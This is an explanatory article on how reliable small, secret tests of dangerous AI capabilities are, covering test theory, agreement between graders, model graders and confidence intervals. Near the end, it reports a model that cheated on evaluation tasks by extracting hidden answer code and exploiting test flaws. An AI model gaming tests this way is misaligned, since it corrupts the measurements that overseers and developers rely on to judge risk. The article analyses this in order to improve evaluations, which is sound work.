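# Reliability and statistical precision of small, secret tests for dangerous AI capabilities

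## What small secret hazard tests are and what makes a score reliable

A hazard test set is a collection of tasks meant to show whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has a capability that could enable serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems. Developers run these tests before they release a model and report the results in a system card, the technical document that accompanies the release. Independent organisations and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also run tests. Many leading developers have set danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will act, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting access. A test score often serves as a proxy for the capability that a threshold describes.

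Many of the test sets are small, with some containing a few dozen tasks and others only two. Outsiders rarely see the tasks, and often only a handful of experts grade the answers. The same model might therefore get a different score from other graders, on another run, or on similar tasks. Psychologists and educational testers have studied this problem in examinations since the early twentieth century, and much of their theory also applies to hazard tests. Most of the published detail about these tests concerns biology and chemistry, but the same statistics apply to tests of cyberattack capabilities.

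### The kinds of hazard test

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions that software can mark against an answer key. A well-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that evaluates AI models. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, and the model must pick all the correct statements from a list and none of the wrong ones. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Question sets can be large. The biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice set, has 1,273 questions.

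In a long written task, the model produces a plan, a protocol or a diagnosis, and a person or another model grades it against a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. Developers sometimes convert one format into the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting hazard tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), reports that OpenAI rewrote a public multiple-choice set about laboratory protocols as open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic.

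Agent tasks give the model tools and let it work through many steps. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a task in which the model analyses measurements of RNA sequences and then designs new ones. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics scored eight attempts per model and compared them with the work of 57 people. OpenAI's November 2026 card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes a longer task, a simulated laboratory project spanning several weeks of work on harmless organisms (the card is quoted at length in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI had not yet decided what score on it would be worrying.

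In expert red teaming, a specialist tries to get dangerous help from the model and rates its responses, rather than giving it a fixed task. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert).

An uplift trial compares people who have a model's help with people who do not. In a trial Anthropic ran in 2025, groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had the model Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans with a detailed rubric. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists no other uplift trial.

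Ho and Berg examined biological testing at eight laboratories in June 2025 and found that the tests leaned towards questions with an answer key. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The percentages come from very few tests: ten in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, four in OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini, and five in Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's ten included three uplift or red-team exercises and two tests that people marked by hand. Meta gave almost no detail, and Ho and Berg found no published information on biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

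When Ho and Berg wrote, the VCT was the only widely used question set on which scores were not yet near the ceiling, and the best model scored 43.8%. By late 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, calls many such tests "pretty much saturated", meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer separate strong models. Developers have turned to newer and more private test material. The biological and chemical section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests, twice the number that Ho and Berg counted in the o3 and o4-mini card. Numerical thresholds have also become more common. Ho and Berg found no test-specific risk thresholds from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, but by October 2026 OpenAI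 was using an indicative threshold of 80% on a test of biological risk knowledge, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026).

Anthropic has not run tests with human participants on every model. Its February 2026 card listed two uplift trials and expert red teaming, some of it with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In July it skipped every test that needed human participants because it said Claude Opus 5 did not push the frontier of capability, and in September it resumed red teaming for Claude Mythos 5.1. Trials in a physical laboratory, which Ho and Berg thought the strongest sceptics would require, have also begun. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises how SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed a 2025 wet-lab study in which language models often gave participants incorrect advice.

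### Why the tests are small, secret and marked by experts

These tests are small because they require so much specialist work. A good task needs a specialist to write it and often another to check it, and a long answer needs a specialist to read it. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of agent tasks in biology, lists rapid, high-volume assessment among its design principles because manual scoring takes so much time. Suitable material can also be scarce. For a test called Bio-Probe, OpenAI wanted experiments whose results no model could have read about, so it collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Experts are even scarcer. OpenAI's pilot of red teaming for new biological threats used two. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's September card, estimates that the human-run tests behind the main verdict may have involved fewer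 than ten experts.

There are two reasons to keep these tests secret. The first is that a detailed task about weapons can itself guide someone who wants one, and even the choice of topics may point to a promising route. The second is to keep the test out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a model's score can overstate its capability when the questions resemble text it has already seen. Anthropic says it is confident that the model is solving a new problem in its RNA task because the sequences are unpublished. Laboratories often withhold more than either reason requires.

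Experts mark the answers because open-ended tasks rarely have an answer key. Software can check multiple-choice answers, but it cannot easily tell an unusual plan that would work from a well-written one that would not. Anthropic's automatic scoring of a design task with ten targets could reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail in practice, and Anthropic intends to drop the test. Experts can catch such errors, but they may disagree with one another.

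### True score, error and reliability

The classical model of test scores separates what would stay the same if the test were repeated from what would not. It treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) defines the true score as the average score that a test taker would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. It is not a fact about how able, or how dangerous, the test taker really is, so a lenient rubric that raises the average also raises the true score. The error is the difference between one result and that average, and it averages out to zero over many repetitions.

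Suppose now that many models take the test. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the variance of the observed scores (the square of their standard deviation, or SD) is the variance of the true scores plus the variance of the errors. The reliability coefficient is the share that comes from true scores:

reliability = variance of *T* / variance of *X*

A coefficient of 1 means that all the differences between models are real, and a coefficient of 0 means that they are all noise. Since the remaining share, 1 − reliability, belongs to error, multiplying it by the observed variance and taking the square root gives the typical size of an error in points:

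standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

If scores have an SD of 20 percentage points and the reliability is 0.9, the standard error of measurement is 20 × √0.1, or about 6.3 points.

The formulas rest on assumptions, for example that repeated versions of the test are equally hard and equally noisy. In a teaching article on the classical model, Lewis (2018) concedes that such assumptions never hold outside simulated data but argues that the formulas are still useful in many settings. The coefficient for a hazard test can also be rough, because a developer that has given a secret set to five models has only five scores from which to estimate an SD.

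A hazard score can be reliable, precise or valid without being the other two, though people use these words interchangeably in ordinary speech. Reliability is how closely a score would repeat with other graders, runs or tasks of the same kind. Precision is how narrowly the score pins down the quantity it estimates, usually shown as an interval. If a model solves the same 6 of 12 tasks on every run, its score is perfectly repeatable from run to run, but 12 tasks give little indication of whether it would solve 35% or 65% of all the tasks the test could have included.

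Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the capability it is said to measure. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that some tests that use genetic sequences can be solved from crude statistics, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its letters. A model that relies on those shortcuts could score 90% every time on thousands of items without showing any understanding of biology, and repeating the test would not reveal the problem. A reliable score is therefore necessary for a sound claim about capability, but not sufficient.

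### Ranking models and placing one against a line

A high reliability coefficient mainly shows that a test can rank its takers. Applying a danger threshold requires judging whether a single model, regardless of how others score, is above or below a fixed point. In the example with an SD of 20, a reliability of 0.9 means the test separates weak models from strong ones very well. But if the alarm line is 60%, a model that scores 56% is less than one standard error below it. The coefficient is high because the models differ so much from one another, which doesn't make the score of a model near the line more precise.

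The same test can lose its high reliability coefficient without becoming noisier. If only the newest models take it, and their scores have an SD of 8 points while the standard error stays at 6.3, error accounts for about 40 of the 64 units of variance and reliability falls to about 0.38. Lee and Harris note that coefficients depend heavily on the group that takes the test, while the standard error of measurement depends on it much less. The standard error is more useful for a decision at a threshold, and it should be the standard error for scores near that threshold, since its size usually varies along the scale.

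Error that affects every model equally does not change the reliability coefficient. If a rubric gives each model eight points too many, the models stay in the same order, but every comparison with the 60% line is wrong by eight points. Educational testers have separate measures for pass-or-fail decisions. Classification consistency measures whether a test taker would land on the same side of the line if tested again, and classification accuracy measures whether the test taker landed on the same side as their true score.

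Real results have fallen close to the threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on each of two long virology tasks as notable. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them, and Claude Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.81. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported the highest score among several versions of the model on each test, to estimate the most the model could do. That is a sensible precaution, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be higher than the true score of the version that earned it.

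### Where the error comes from

**The choice of tasks.** The tasks in a set are a sample of those that could have been written, and a different sample would have been a little harder or easier for any given model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions should do about as well on other questions from that set, but this may not hold for real attacks, which do not come from a standard set. Tasks also tend to come in families that share a source, template, scenario or author. Results within a family are correlated, so a set can provide less independent information than its number of tasks suggests.

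**Variation between runs.** A run is one attempt by the model at a task under fixed settings. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and in a long task a small early difference can grow over many steps. Testers therefore repeat their tests. Anthropic sampled eight attempts on its RNA task, and SecureBio ran the VCT at least ten times. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that, on a test of which biology questions a model refuses, the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One model's score for answering harmless questions jumped from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026, while most models' scores stayed flat.

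**Graders.** Three chemistry experts rated the help they got from Claude Mythos 5.1. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3 on the five-step scale. The third gave it a 0. If the first two entered a 3, the panel's median is 3 and its mean is 2, and replacing one expert could have changed either figure. Statistics of agreement between graders measure this kind of spread.

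**Test settings.** The prompt, the tools, the time allowed and the handling of refusals all affect a score, sometimes more than all other factors combined. The largest reported jump is in cybersecurity, where GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a benchmark, then 71% at the first attempt when given better supporting software, as Barnett and Thiergart recount. Smaller changes matter when scores are close. When Anthropic updated its version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not regard the differences as meaningful.

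The way a test counts refusals can determine whether a model's score crosses a line. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biology, has the same weights (the numbers that training produces) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. It scored 78.3% on the knowledge test with the 80% line, compared with 63.3% for GPT-6 Astra. To estimate what safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the biology model's score to 85.0%, above the line, as Infobae reports.

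Differences between tasks, runs and graders scatter the score, and averaging over more of them reduces the scatter. A setting that stays fixed throughout a test instead shifts every result in the same direction, so repetition makes the score look more secure without removing the shift. Lee and Harris hold that no single definition of a repetition is correct. The investigator has to decide which conditions should vary based on how the score will be used. Rerunning the same tasks with the same graders measures test-retest stability, the degree to which the same model gets the same score when the same test is run again, but not how much the score depends on which tasks were chosen. Reporting that result as the reliability of the whole test understates the error.

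### An invented example

The calculations use one invented example. A developer has a secret hazard test of 40 tasks, grouped into 10 families of four tasks that share a scenario. Two expert graders mark each answer as a success or a failure. The developer has set an alarm line at 60%, or 24 tasks, and has said it will treat a model that scores at or above the line as having the dangerous capability. A new model scores 20 of 40, or 50%.

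## Getting expert and automated graders to agree

In the invented example, the score of 20 out of 40 comes from two experts, A and B. They marked every answer separately, disagreed about some, and then settled on a single mark for each. How often they disagreed and how they resolved those disagreements can determine whether the model scores above or below the alarm line.

### The grading procedure

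Grading starts with a rubric that breaks a broad question, such as whether a plan would work, into smaller ones that an expert can answer from the text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rubric of 14 weighted pass-or-fail items for plans that novices wrote in a small uplift trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial by Amazon, in which experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage of a plan on 11-point scales and estimated its chance of success as a percentage. Pass-or-fail items leave graders less room to differ, but they don't distinguish a plan that narrowly fails from one that is nonsense.

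The graders then mark a shared sample of answers blind, without seeing one another's marks or knowing which model produced an answer. In an uplift trial they also shouldn't know whether the writer had a model's help, and Amazon's experts didn't know this. The organisers measure how well the marks agree, the graders discuss the answers they marked differently, and someone rewrites the rubric lines that caused the disagreements. A second round of blind marking shows whether the new wording helped. It should use fresh answers, because graders remember how they marked the old ones. Once the graders have marked the full set, they settle the remaining disputes by discussion, majority vote or handing them to another expert.

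Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) followed most of these steps for a test of how well models understand malicious web requests, described in *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*. They measured agreement with kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the first blind round, three security experts reached 0.71 to 0.80 on the severity of an attack but only 0.22 to 0.41 on its intent. The team then defined each mark on the intent scale more firmly, and agreement on intent rose to between 0.53 and 0.65. After the experts saw and discussed one another's views, it reached 0.93 to 0.97.

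Sun and colleagues are right not to count that last figure as evidence of reliability. People who have just agreed on an answer will give the same answer, whether or not another panel would have reached it. They rely instead on a fourth expert, who checked 200 entries and reached a kappa of 0.82 on severity. A check like this is most convincing when the extra expert marks the answers before seeing the agreed labels. A developer that reports a single agreement figure should say at which stage it was measured, since the figure for this task could have been anything from 0.22 to 0.97.

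### Agreement in the 40-task example

Suppose the two experts' blind marks on the 40 answers came out like this:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| **A fails** | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| **Total** | 21 | 19 | 40 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both graders, here (18 + 14) / 40, or 80%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If A had given 23 passes at random and B had given 21, the probability that both passed an answer would be 23/40 × 21/40, or about 0.302, and the probability that both failed it would be 17/40 × 19/40, or about 0.202. They would therefore agree on about 50.4% of the answers on average.

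Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.800 − 0.504) / (1 − 0.504) ≈ 0.60

*iRULER* (2026), a study of automated essay feedback, follows a common convention that labels kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These labels aren't tied to any particular decision, and they suggest more certainty than 40 answers can give. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for this kappa at roughly 0.35 to 0.85, which ranges from weak to excellent agreement. With fewer items the interval can include zero, as in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which compared experts' ranking of 17 security risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents and found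 a weighted kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57.

For a danger threshold, the number of disputed answers is often more useful than kappa. The experts split on eight answers and settled two of them as passes, which gave the model a score of 20. It would have scored 18 (45%) if they had settled all eight as failures, and 26 (65%) if they had settled all eight as passes. The alarm line is at 24, so the verdict would change if they settled six as passes instead of two. A's marks give 23 and B's give 21, both below the line, but a third expert who settled the disputes could still put the model above it.

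A developer can limit this freedom by choosing the rule before anyone sees the marks. The cautious rule counts an answer as a pass if either expert passes it, which gives 26 passes. Requiring both experts to pass it gives 18. Reporting both numbers next to the settled score takes no extra grading and shows readers how much the score depends on how disagreements were settled. The range from 18 to 26 reflects only the answers on which the experts differed. If both experts wrongly failed a plan that would have worked, the mistake is among the 32 answers they agreed on, and no measure of agreement will reveal it.

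### When passes are rare

Kappa can fall even when graders agree more often. Suppose a weaker model takes the same test. Both experts fail the same 34 answers and pass the same one, while A alone passes three others and B alone passes another two. They now agree on 35 of 40 answers, or 87.5%. But A passed only four answers and B only three, and two people passing that many at random would agree on 84% of the answers, nearly always on a failure. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.84) / (1 − 0.84), or about 0.22.

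The low kappa of 0.22 reflects real disagreement. Of the six answers that at least one expert passed, the two experts agreed on only one. They are good at recognising failures but have shown almost no ability to agree on what a success looks like, which is what a hazard test is meant to detect. Their disagreement doesn't threaten the verdict here, because even if every disputed answer passed, the model would have only 6 of 40. A report that gives the full two-by-two table lets readers see both the disagreement and how little it could change the score.

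The same effect appears in real marking. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84% of the answers on average, but the average kappa was only 0.61. The gap was widest for the two models that were rarely correct (14% and 17% of answers). A developer that tests successive models with the same graders should therefore expect kappa to change as the models improve, even if the graders work exactly as before.

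### Ordered scales and larger panels

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which makes little sense for a scale such as Anthropic's red-teaming scale from 0 to 4. Weighted kappa counts small disagreements less than large ones. With quadratic weights, the most common kind, scores of 3 and 4 count as one unit of disagreement, while scores of 3 and 0 count as nine.

Often not every expert marks every answer, which rules out some versions of kappa for more than two graders. In *MATRI* (2026), an evaluation of a maternal-health assistant, three experts marked 18 of the 59 informational answers, two marked 25 and one marked 16. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice for several graders, would have required discarding the partly marked answers, so *MATRI* calculated weighted kappa for each pair of experts on the answers both had marked.

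Krippendorff's alpha handles such gaps directly. It compares the disagreement that the graders actually showed with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all the marks among the answers:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of graders, and with pass-or-fail marks, ordered scales or numerical scores, as long as disagreement is suitably defined for each. For the two experts in the example, alpha is 0.60, almost the same as kappa, and it drops to 0.23 when passes are rare. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 and treat anything under 0.67 as too weak to support conclusions.

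For numerical scores the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It splits the variance of the marks into a part that comes from real differences between answers, a part that comes from some graders being stricter than others, and a remainder:

ICC = *V*(answers) / (*V*(answers) + *V*(graders) + *V*(remainder))

This version measures absolute agreement for a single grader. Another version omits the grader term, so it ignores any difference in strictness that applies equally to every answer. That version is acceptable for ranking models, but a fixed alarm threshold requires the one that includes the grader term.

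| Measure | Suitable marks | Graders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Pass/fail, other categories | Two | Includes agreement by luck |
| Cohen's kappa | Pass/fail, other unordered categories | Two | Falls when one mark is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered scales with a few steps | Two | Depends on the choice of weights |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pass/fail, ordered scales, numerical scores | Two or more, with gaps | Falls when most marks are the same |
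| ICC | Numerical scores | Two or more | Falls when the answers are much alike |

### Published figures for hazard tests

Few agreement figures have been published for biological, chemical and cyber tests. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of chemical and biological misuse, reports the most detailed ones. Three experts used 100-point scales to score 50 exchanges for how well the model resisted attempts to extract harmful help, and 50 responses for how usable their harmful content was. They didn't know which model they were marking. The ICC was 0.91 for resistance and 0.85 for harmful content. When the experts reduced each case to a verdict, kappa was about 0.7.

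These are good figures, but one of the experts was much stricter than the other two. The three experts' average scores were 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 for resistance, and 46.1, 43.7 and 36.3 for harmful content. The ICC stayed high because the cases differed from one another by far more than the experts did. If a developer had set a threshold of 60 on the resistance scale and hired only one of the three, the average would have fallen above or below it depending on which expert they hired.

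In cybersecurity, Sun and colleagues' first-round kappas were much lower for intent than for severity. For *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025), two researchers marked models' answers about software security, with kappas of 0.41 on 237 answers and 0.42 on 365 others. A senior colleague then resolved their differences. None of these figures comes from a test that decided whether a developer released a model. They suggest that specialists can agree well on some hazard-related material, but they don't justify assuming good agreement on a new test with a new rubric.

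### Experts who disagree systematically

Qualified experts can disagree widely even after careful preparation. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from four language models on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and the likelihood of harm. They had detailed descriptions of each point on a five-point scale and a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences. The pooled ICC for a single rater was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected differences between the replies. The ICCs for individual factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Disagreement was among the highest on replies about suicide and self-harm.

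The disagreement was largely systematic. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The widest gap was over whether a reply made clear the limits of an AI system. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 on this factor, the strict one gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. In later interviews, the strict psychiatrist explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not pretend to be therapy.

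One standard remedy for noisy graders is to average more of them. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of *k* graders from the reliability *r* of a single one:

reliability of *k* graders = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For three psychiatrists this gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or about 0.52, in line with the 0.525 that Jafari and colleagues calculated from the ratings themselves. The formula can also be turned round to find how many graders a target *R* requires:

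*k* = *R*(1 − *r*) / (*r*(1 − *R*))

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 requires 11 psychiatrists, since 0.8 × 0.731 / (0.269 × 0.2) is about 10.9. The factor on the limits of AI has an ICC of 0.087, so it requires 42 psychiatrists. Few developers could find that many specialists for a hazard test, so when the ICC is this low, a developer would do better to fix the rubric than to add graders.

The formula assumes that graders are interchangeable members of one pool and make independent errors. Even when that holds, a reliability of 0.8 means only that another 11 graders from the same pool would produce similar averages, which could still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues make a related objection to averaging. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 and another gives it a 2, the mean of 3 represents neither one's view of what a good reply is.

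The psychiatrists' disagreement may be less of a concern for someone grading plans for laboratory work, because they were judging replies in an area where good practice is itself disputed. The replies may also have been similar in quality, since each psychiatrist's average score was between about 3.6 and 4.2 out of 5, and an ICC falls when the items being rated differ little. But the disagreement over the limits of AI could arise in any field, because two experts can interpret the same rubric line differently and each apply it consistently. A rubric that stated whether an explicit reminder was necessary would have removed much of that disagreement without changing either psychiatrist's mind, though the rubric's author would then have chosen the standard.

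The psychiatrists also disagreed more on that same factor about GPT-5's replies than about those of the other three models. A developer therefore can't assume that its graders' agreement on last year's model will hold for this year's, whose answers may be longer, more polished or wrong in less obvious ways.

### Disagreement as error and as information

People who build safety tests differ on what low agreement means. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them for *Between Rigor and Reality*, whose work covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity. Some saw disagreement as a defect to remove. One had run repeated training sessions and several rounds of marking to get clinicians to agree on what counted as harm. Another complained that even famous image-recognition tests, where the right answer is easy to check, had serious problems with agreement.

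Others thought that a safety test should record disagreement among graders. One developer pointed out that stereotypes differ between parts of the world, so a test that forces graders to agree on a single answer leaves out some of the people it is meant to protect. On this view, the test should cover the range of opinions, and a high kappa may only show that the graders came from similar backgrounds.

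The question "would this protocol work?" fits the first view better, because a laboratory could in principle settle it. If two experts give opposite answers about the same protocol, used by the same people with the same equipment, they can't both be right. It makes sense to average their opinions or find a better-informed expert, but not to preserve both answers as equally valid.

When experts disagree about whether a protocol would work, their disagreement is useful evidence. They may interpret "work" differently, with one imagining a skilled team making several attempts and the other a novice making one. The protocol may also be a borderline case that nobody could be sure about. It is therefore worth keeping each expert's mark and asking for a probability of success instead of a pass or fail. Nobody will carry out a dangerous protocol to see who was right, but testers can check the same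 experts on harmless protocols whose outcomes the testers already know.

The second view is stronger for questions that contain a value judgement. Whether a piece of help is worrying enough to score 3 on a five-point scale depends partly on how much risk the expert thinks society should accept. More laboratory evidence would not resolve disagreement about that, and taking the median score would hide it.

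### Language models as graders

Developers often let a language model apply the rubric instead of an expert. OpenAI did this for a test of errors in biological protocols, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A model can mark thousands of answers overnight without fatigue, but developers need a separate experiment to find out whether its marks mean the same as an expert's.

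*LabCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for turning written laboratory protocols into machine instructions, has a sound design for that experiment. The team sampled 30% of the responses from each combination of model and task category. Two biologists independently marked each sampled response using the same rubric as the model grader. They didn't know which model had written the response or what grade the model grader had given it.

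The comparison should check both whether the graders rank cases in the same order and whether they give similar scores. Jin and colleagues compared their model grader with the average of the three experts. The rankings were broadly similar, with rank correlations of 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for harmful content, but the model grader's scores were 23.8 points higher for resistance and 18.4 points higher for harmful content. It therefore rated models as better at refusing, and their harmful answers as more usable, than the experts did. Subtracting a constant would not fix this, because the gap for resistance was largest in the exchanges that the experts considered most unsafe.

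When a test uses a threshold, an error of that size matters more than the ranking. The model grader's average scores for the 12 models' harmful content ranged from 69 to 78. After Jin and colleagues adjusted the scale to match the experts, the averages ranged from 51 to 57. They set no threshold, but all 12 models would have been above a threshold of 60 before the adjustment and below it afterwards. They use their grader only to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

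Close average scores are not enough to show agreement either. Sun and colleagues used a model to grade explanations of web attacks. Its average score was 4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.81 from two experts, and 94% of its scores were within one point of theirs, but the ICC was only 0.49. Nearly all the answers scored close to the maximum, so there was little variation in the scores, and the comparison provides little evidence of how the model would grade answers of mixed quality.

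#### Bias that graders share

Adding model graders and checking that they agree is cheaper than hiring experts, but it can't reveal a bias that all the models share. Jin and colleagues had graders from five other model families mark 360 of the responses for harmful content. For responses from most families, the main grader's scores were only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher than the average of the other five. Its scores were 18.4 points higher than the experts' on the sample the experts graded, so all six model graders seem to share most of that gap.

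The main grader, GPT-4o-mini, also scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other graders did, which suggests that it judged its own family's answers differently. This is a particular problem for developers, who often use their own models as graders. *Skewed Score* (2025) shows how to estimate such effects with a regression that has separate terms for the grader, the model that wrote the answer and particular pairings of the two. It demonstrates the method on simulated data. To separate favouritism from a real difference in quality, the data must include human scores for the same answers.

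Experts can share a bias too. Two experts who trained in the same kind of laboratory may both fail a plan because it uses an unfamiliar method, and so agree with each other for a bad reason. Drawing graders from different backgrounds reduces this risk but will probably lower kappa.

#### Drift when the grader changes

Model graders are often very consistent with themselves, but this doesn't show that they agree with experts. In *iRULER*, one model marked each essay five times, and alpha across the five runs was at least 0.82 on every criterion. On language use, the model's agreement with itself was 0.92, while its agreement with experts was 0.66.

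Changing the grader introduces more variation than repeating an assessment with the same one. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess records of AI agents doing research, on scales from 0 to 1. The median difference between two assessments of a record was 0.04 when the same model did both and 0.08 when a different model did the second. These differences remained despite steps to keep the assessments stable. The model answered narrow questions instead of awarding an overall grade, some questions went to a vote of three, and software checked that every passage it quoted appeared in the record.

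Differences between graders can be larger when the grading is less structured. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three then-leading models judged whether research plans met rubric items, and kappa between them was only 0.37 to 0.42. So if a developer switches to a newer grader model between two releases, a change in the score may come from the grader rather than the model under test. Keeping the same grader version prevents this until the provider withdraws that version. A more durable safeguard is to keep a set of expert-marked answers and have any new grader mark them before it replaces the old one.

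### When the scoring rule decides the result

Graders can agree on everything that happened in a test without settling the score, because someone still has to choose how each kind of event counts. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 when estimating the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often, and METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it exploited flaws in the test to learn about the checks it had to pass.

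| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest, even though all three come from the same attempts by the same model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval became so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its view that the model was not far beyond its competitors on other test results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in capabilities.

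There is an argument for each rule. A model that reads the answer from a hidden file has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill. But counting it as a failure may understate its skill, since the model might have completed the task if the shortcut had not been there. In a test of hacking, finding an unintended way in may even be the capability the test is meant to measure. The choice of rule could also decide the result in the invented example. If the model had reached the goal on four of its 20 failed tasks by exploiting a flaw in the test, counting those four as passes would raise its total to 24, exactly on the alarm line.

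## Putting an interval around a score from a few dozen tasks

The graders in the invented example settled on 20 passes out of 40. Another set of 40 tasks would probably have given a different number, perhaps 17 or 24, even with the same model, graders and rules. A confidence interval shows how large such differences are likely to be. If a tester repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value.

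### Which tasks the score stands for

A score of 50% may describe how well the model does on these 40 tasks, or estimate how well it would do on the wider range of tasks they represent. *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If a model gave the same answers every time and the marks were beyond dispute, its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain, because the test could have used other tasks. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

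Claims about hazards have to be based on generalized accuracy, because a person planning an attack would bring problems that aren't in the test. All the intervals below are therefore for accuracy on the wider range of tasks.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual justification for these intervals. It treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption simplifies the mathematics, but no one builds a hazard test that way. Specialists write tasks about the fields they know, keep the ones a colleague can mark, and may drop the ones that earlier models solved easily. A critic could fairly object that an interval based on random sampling has no meaning for a hand-picked set of tasks.

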